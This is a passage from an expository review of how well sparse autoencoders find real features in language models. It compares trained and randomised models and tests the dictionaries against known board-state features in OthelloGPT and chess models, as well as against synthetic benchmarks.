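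A median can hide a split like this. If 60% of a dictionary's features score 0.8 and the rest score 0.1, the median is 0.8. A dictionary whose features all score 0.5 has a lower median, even though none of its features are as obscure as the 40% that score 0.1 in the first dictionary.

In human ratings, the shuffled model's features again formed two groups, one at zero and one higher, but both scored below the trained model's features. This was partly because the rubric gives points when the tokens a feature promotes make sense. Features in a model with random weights can't get those points, so even a perfect single-token feature could score at most 11 out of 14.

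When Claude used the explanations to pick out promoted tokens, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one. Chance-level accuracy is unsurprising with random weights, but it confirms that structure in the text isn't enough to pass the test.

The trained model had single-token features too, especially in small dictionaries. One fired on the token "P" at the start of words. This seemed odd, because the model could learn what usually follows "P" without using its MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues thought the model had many features for "P" in different contexts, which a small dictionary merged into one. In larger dictionaries, the feature split into several that fired in different contexts and had different effects on the predicted tokens.

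### Randomised Pythia models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Thomas Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol, extended the control to deeper models. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of the models:

- the trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any training;
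- a model with every weight replaced by Gaussian noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output weights left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise instead of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

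Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions, with 32 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers sampled 100 features from each. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write explanations of these features, and then to apply the explanations in EleutherAI's fuzzing and detection tests.

The trained and randomised models got similar scores at every size, far closer to each other than to those of the control, which the researchers expected to perform at chance. The result also held in Pythia-160M for dictionaries with 16 to 128 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and in two of the models for autoencoders trained on a billion tokens.

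Measures of reconstruction were broadly similar too. Loss recovered was the exception. It is meaningless for a randomised model, because the model predicts text very badly whether or not a reconstruction replaces its activations.

The published examples include a real version of the "Stark" feature. At layer 20 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with fully random weights, one feature fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation, that it responded to individuals or entities with authority over something, missed even this simple pattern. Another feature, from a model that kept its trained embeddings, fired on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

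Heap and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion since the first version of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which suggested that autoencoders give only limited insight into what a model has learned. The version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, argues that high average scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found features involved in learned computation. The researchers now explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something extra in trained models.

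### Why a random network can look interpretable

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves it. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

A random matrix changes the directions but leaves the sparse list $z$ unchanged, so there is still a sparse description for an autoencoder to find.

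The second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. To test this, the researchers generated synthetic data using Conjecture's 2022 method and passed it through an untrained two-layer network with a ReLU. They did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation but no hidden features. They then measured how sparse an autoencoder could be at a given level of reconstruction accuracy.

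Before passing through the random network, the synthetic data could be described much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that a random network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. The researchers didn't settle whether sparsity in transformers comes more from the input or from the network itself. If much of it comes from the network itself, a sparse dictionary that fits a layer well is weak evidence that the model learned superposition in training.

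### Measures that separated trained from random

Heap and colleagues suspected that the randomised models had only simple features, so they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

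A feature with both high entropy and a good explanation score is more informative than one with high entropy alone. The control's features had high entropy but low scores. They fired on many tokens for no reason that an explanation could capture. At 6.9 billion parameters, some of the trained model's features had both high entropy and good scores. In the randomised versions, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its explanation tended to be. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy is only a rough stand-in for abstractness.

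Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, had raised much the same objection. One argued that single-token features are the easiest to explain, and noted that all the examples from the randomised models were of this kind. The same commenter had found a feature in a trained model that responded to a token's position, and didn't expect a random model to have one. Another blamed the evaluation methods rather than the autoencoders. The entropy results support both objections, but they don't make the average scores a better measure.

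For a trained model, comparing dictionaries from different training runs can help to identify the simpler features. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this for GPT-2, the features that didn't recur tended to describe the surface of the text. Their explanations contained the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The word "phrase" was more common in explanations of stable features, at 32.0% compared with 4.1%.

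Some other interpretability methods are less likely to find features in a model with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable groups of individual dimensions, without an autoencoder. The search found no features in 200 attempts on randomised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. It found one in a randomised Mistral 7B, which grouped unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

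But ordinary probes can have the same problem as autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to detect the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations, then repeated this on 100 randomised copies of the model. Only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The paper argues that probe results should be measured by how much a trained model improves on a random one, because a comparison with guessing also gives the model credit for structure already in the input.

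### Partly random dictionaries on trained models

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. Their main tests used dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B. The table shows averages over three training runs at layer 12 for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. The probing score measures how well a simple classifier recognised a concept from one or five features, and guessing would score 0.5.

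| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The researchers overstate their results when they say in their summary that the random baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. Across three model layers and two autoencoder designs, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. However, the margins were often surprisingly small. The researchers suggest that, with tens of thousands of features, some will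 line up with any given concept by chance.

The editing test has a similar weakness. In one example, the goal is to make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving the language spoken there as French. Researchers train a mask that selects which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A trained mask can combine many imprecise features, so a good score doesn't show that any one of them is right.

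The researchers also kept the decoder directions closer to their random starting directions, requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 instead of 0.8. A decoder direction could then reach a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a target perpendicular to its start, down from 0.6. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637, so these tests hardly depend on precise directions.

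Korznikov and colleagues noticed that ordinary training can also leave decoder directions close to where they started. One autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved.

The best-matched features from 2023 had probably moved far from their random starting directions. Suppose two dictionaries start from unrelated random directions, and one feature in each moves towards the same target until its cosine with its starting direction is 0.8. Each feature then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the target, so their cosine with each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. For the two features to match at 0.9, each needs a cosine of about 0.95 with the target, so they must have moved nearly all the way to it.

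The researchers describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They propose the partly random dictionaries as a standard baseline that new designs should clearly beat.

### Which of the 2023 results depend on the text?

The automated scores are weak evidence of what a model has learned. The features' lead over neurons doesn't strengthen that evidence, because the shuffled model's features also outscored the trained model's neurons. The lead still supports the narrower claim that learned features are easier to explain than neurons.

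There is particular reason to doubt that the EleutherAI group's scores reflected the model rather than the text it read. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward through the layers, and most of the features Riggs described in July 2023 responded to single words or closely related ones. The learned features' lead in September was also largest in the early layers, which are closest to the embeddings. Cunningham and colleagues compared directions within trained models, so their comparison can't show how much of the lead came from the text.

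Heap and colleagues tested a dictionary only twice as large as the residual stream of Pythia-1B, the same ratio as in the September comparison. Its explanation scores were similar to those of their larger dictionaries. A dictionary trained on a randomised Pythia-70M might therefore have scored well in the September comparison too, although that comparison used a different scoring method.

Anthropic's human ratings are stronger evidence, because features from the trained model scored higher than features from the shuffled one. The similarity between features from its two language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were run on the same text. A feature for a single token would have a close counterpart in the other model even if neither had learned anything. The shared text does not as easily explain why matching features also had similar effects on the tokens each model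 predicted.

The random-model results do little to weaken the evidence from the 2023 interventions. Structure in the text could produce a feature that fires on Arabic script, but it couldn't make a shuffled model predict Arabic characters when that feature is active. Likewise, the name-swapping experiment only works on a model that can complete the sentence.

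## Did the method find features that were known to be there?

Models trained on board games give researchers some known features to check a method against, which ordinary language models lack. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs, the player flips them to their own colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million random games. Its training data listed only the moves and didn't show the board.

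Even so, the model's activations contain the state of the board. A linear probe trained on the correct answers can classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's disc. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the probe's accuracy at 99.4% in *From States to Dynamics*.

The model also uses this information to predict moves. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited the activations along the probe's directions to change what was on a square. The model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the altered board, with almost no errors. The model also seems to have no second copy of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the researchers removed the first probe's directions, and a new probe then did no better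 than guessing.

An Othello board has 64 squares, each with three possible states, which gives 192 known properties. These are only a partial answer key, because a probe can't show that the model represents each square as a separate feature. The answer key also depends on how the properties are defined. Researchers first trained linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, and these were wrong at least 20% of the time. When they trained probes to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, the error fell to as little as 0.5%.

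### Nine features out of 180

In 2024, Robert Huben, a co-author of the September 2023 paper, tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find features for the state of each board square without labels. He trained his own version of OthelloGPT, with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and fitted linear probes at layer 6. He counted a direction as a good detector if its AUROC was above 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. The probes met this threshold for 180 of the 192 properties of the squares. The other 12 concerned the four central squares, which are never empty.

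The autoencoder used the September design, with tied weights and a bias only in the encoder. It had 1,024 features, about 122 of them active at each position, and left 17% of the variance unexplained. The probes had passed the threshold 180 times, but only 9 of the autoencoder's features passed it.

All nine features detected whether a square was empty. This is the easy part, because a square stays filled once someone plays there. Knowing whose disc is on it requires tracking every flip. The best feature for that had an AUROC of 0.86, but it was for a corner, where discs never flip. The best feature for a non-corner square had an AUROC of 0.83.

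Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds, and the same simple features kept appearing, mostly near the centre and in the corners. In these runs, some corner features also passed the threshold for telling whose disc was on the square, but no features for other squares did. Someone comparing the runs would have judged the recurring features reliable, but would not have learned that features for most of the board were missing.

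### Was the test fair?

Commenters on Huben's report raised several objections. One was that his model was much worse than the original OthelloGPT, with an error rate of 5% in predicting legal moves, compared with 0.01%. But a group working with Nanda had trained autoencoders of various sizes on the original model, also at layer 6, and found very similar results, so the quality of Huben's model probably wasn't the main problem.

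The choice of layer mattered more. One commenter running similar experiments had found more single-square features in the middle layers, and suggested that by the final layers the model mainly needs information about which moves are legal. When Huben tried other layers, he found up to 30 good detectors at layer 3. Separating the encoder and decoder weights gave a small further improvement, and he revised his main result to 33 out of 180. Another commenter thought the autoencoders were substantially undertrained and suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data.

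A more basic objection was that single squares may be the wrong features to look for. If several squares often hold the same player's discs at the same time, the L1 penalty is lower for one combined feature than for a separate feature for each square. The penalty favours a single feature for "the" in physics text for the same reason. Huben found a combined feature that fired when squares F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly when E2 to E6 did.

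The board is also an awkward case for a method that assumes sparsity. Each square has one true property, so a third of the 192 properties are true at any time. In the synthetic data of 2022, only about 1% of the directions were active.

Even the probe's 192 separate directions may not be the simplest description. Lee and colleagues rebuilt them from one vector per square, one per state and a shared rule for combining the two. This version used 42% fewer parameters and still read the board with 99% accuracy. They don't claim that the model itself works this way. If it does, a dictionary of separate directions is the wrong form of description, and an autoencoder could score perfectly on single squares without having found the model's own units.

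### Letting several features describe a board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, addressed the problem of combinations by scoring dictionaries in two ways. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two models, the original OthelloGPT and a chess model trained on 16 million human games.

- Coverage looks for one feature per property. For each property, such as "there is a knight on F3", it takes the F1 score of the best single feature, then averages these scores.
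- Board reconstruction lets features work together. A feature counts as evidence for a property if the property is true at least 95% of the times that the feature fires. On new games, the researchers fill in every property for which such a feature is active, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

Suppose a disc is on D3 in 100 positions, and four features each fire on a different 25 of them and nowhere else. Each feature is always right but misses three-quarters of the cases, so its F1 score is 0.4. Together, the four features identify all 100 positions. The dictionary would therefore score only 0.4 for D3 on coverage, but 1 on board reconstruction.

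The table shows the best scores for the contents of squares, leaving out empty ones.

| Game and measure | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained model | Autoencoder, model with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

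The autoencoders captured most of the board, but usually not as one feature per square. They did worse than the probes, so some of the information was missing from the features or hard to read from them. These were the best results from several designs, and the L1 design of 2023 did consistently worse than a version whose penalty moved closer to counting active features during training.

The Othello coverage scores are probably too low. Cao and colleagues noticed that the scoring code ignores empty squares but divides by all 192 properties, so a perfect dictionary would get only 0.667. If this applies to the 2024 figures, the corrected scores would be about 0.78 instead of 0.52, and about 0.41 instead of 0.27 for the random model. The random model's score may mean very little, because a feature that always fired would score about 0.4 on a property that is true a quarter of the time.

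That would be a much better result than Huben's, since at layer 6 his only good detectors of which player's disc was on a square were for corners. The two tests used different thresholds, but Karvonen and colleagues also had dictionaries four to eight times larger. They trained on 300 million activations, while Huben trained on about 5 million, using each four times.

### Which chess concepts did single features find?

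Chess also has properties that involve more than one square. The table compares the F1 scores of a linear probe and the best single feature, with the best single feature from a randomised model as a control.

| Property | Linear probe | Best feature, trained model | Best feature, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
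| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The en passant result is impressive because the autoencoder found, without labels, a feature for a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent advances a pawn two squares. The high score for queens is much weaker evidence, because the random model did almost as well. Karvonen and colleagues note that such scores can be high when a property correlates with the move number.

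The low scores seem to have different causes. The probe could detect whether the player could give check, but no single feature detected this much better than a feature from a random model, which looks like a failure of the autoencoder. The probe also did poorly on forks and pins, so the model may not represent them as linear directions.

Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by sparsity and loss recovered, but these measures also showed that the larger ones contained more of the known properties. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses a similar test to choose dictionaries for another chess model, keeping those whose best features most accurately detect 93 labelled concepts.

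Newer designs haven't clearly solved the problem. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must each reconstruct the activations. Its best scores on the board-game measures were about the same as those of older designs. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, each with roughly 220 active features, and found board reconstruction scores ranging from 0.46 to 0.94. They matched the dictionaries by sparsity instead of choosing the best one for each design, so the low scores may partly reflect unsuitable settings.

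### Realistic synthetic data

Synthetic data can come with a complete list of the true features, and recent synthetic tests are much harder than the one autoencoders passed in 2022. The standard dataset in SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog", and some tend to occur together.

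Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on these data and measured how well each learned feature detected its closest true one. The best design had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. The design with the best reconstruction was poor at finding the true features. Since every true feature in these data is a direction, the failures can't be due to features being represented in some other way. However, the dictionaries were deliberately too small to hold all the features, which made them more likely to learn mixtures.

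Dictionary size can't explain every failure. Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features in their synthetic data equally common and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but BatchTopK closely matched only 3, while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether common quality measures give higher scores to autoencoders that recover more true features. One measure, which removes features to correct a biased classifier, tended to give better autoencoders lower scores when it removed many features at once. The most reliable measure was a version of the 113-dataset probing test. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability scores, which the 2023 papers relied on most, because synthetic features have no text to explain. Those scores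 therefore remain untested against known features.

### A language model with known parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which the features a sparse autoencoder should find are known. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but the model keeps only the 8 strongest for each token and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 vectors from a known list of 8,192, which is the kind of structure a sparse autoencoder assumes.

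The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model given explanations of the neurons could tell text that activated them from other text with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on the output of the third layer, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest learned direction was 0.465. Random directions would score about 0.24, so the autoencoder had learned something about the true vectors, but most of its directions were far from them. Changing the sparsity or using newer designs gave average similarities between 0.365 and 0.469.

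A transcoder did better, with a similarity of 0.709. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it has to approximate the layer's computation. The autoencoder is trained only on the output, which many different dictionaries can reconstruct well.

This is some of the best evidence that a sparse autoencoder can miss the right directions in a trained language model even when its assumptions hold. It doesn't directly test the 2023 dictionaries, because those used an L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues also decomposed the neurons' activations, whereas the autoencoder here was given only the layer's output.

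### Missing features and missing concepts

The main lesson is that a model may represent and use a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Huben's improved dictionaries missed 147 of the 180 single-square features that a simple probe could detect. Huben worried that an autoencoder trained on a much more capable AI might similarly yield plenty of interpretable features but miss the concepts people were looking for. The 2023 dictionaries could have had similar gaps without anyone noticing.

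The features researchers do find may still be interpretable, and even an incomplete dictionary can contain thousands of interpretable features. For example, the feature for F2 to F6 has a clear meaning, although it wasn't on Huben's list. Karvonen and colleagues found a chess feature that fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested how many features had clear meanings by trying to predict each feature's activity from hand-written properties of a 6-by-6 Othello board. Simple rules matched 35.8% of the autoencoder features in the first layer almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99), but only 6.8% in the sixth. The thesis attributes the unexplained features mainly to gaps in the list of properties, so many of them may have meanings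 that those properties didn't cover.
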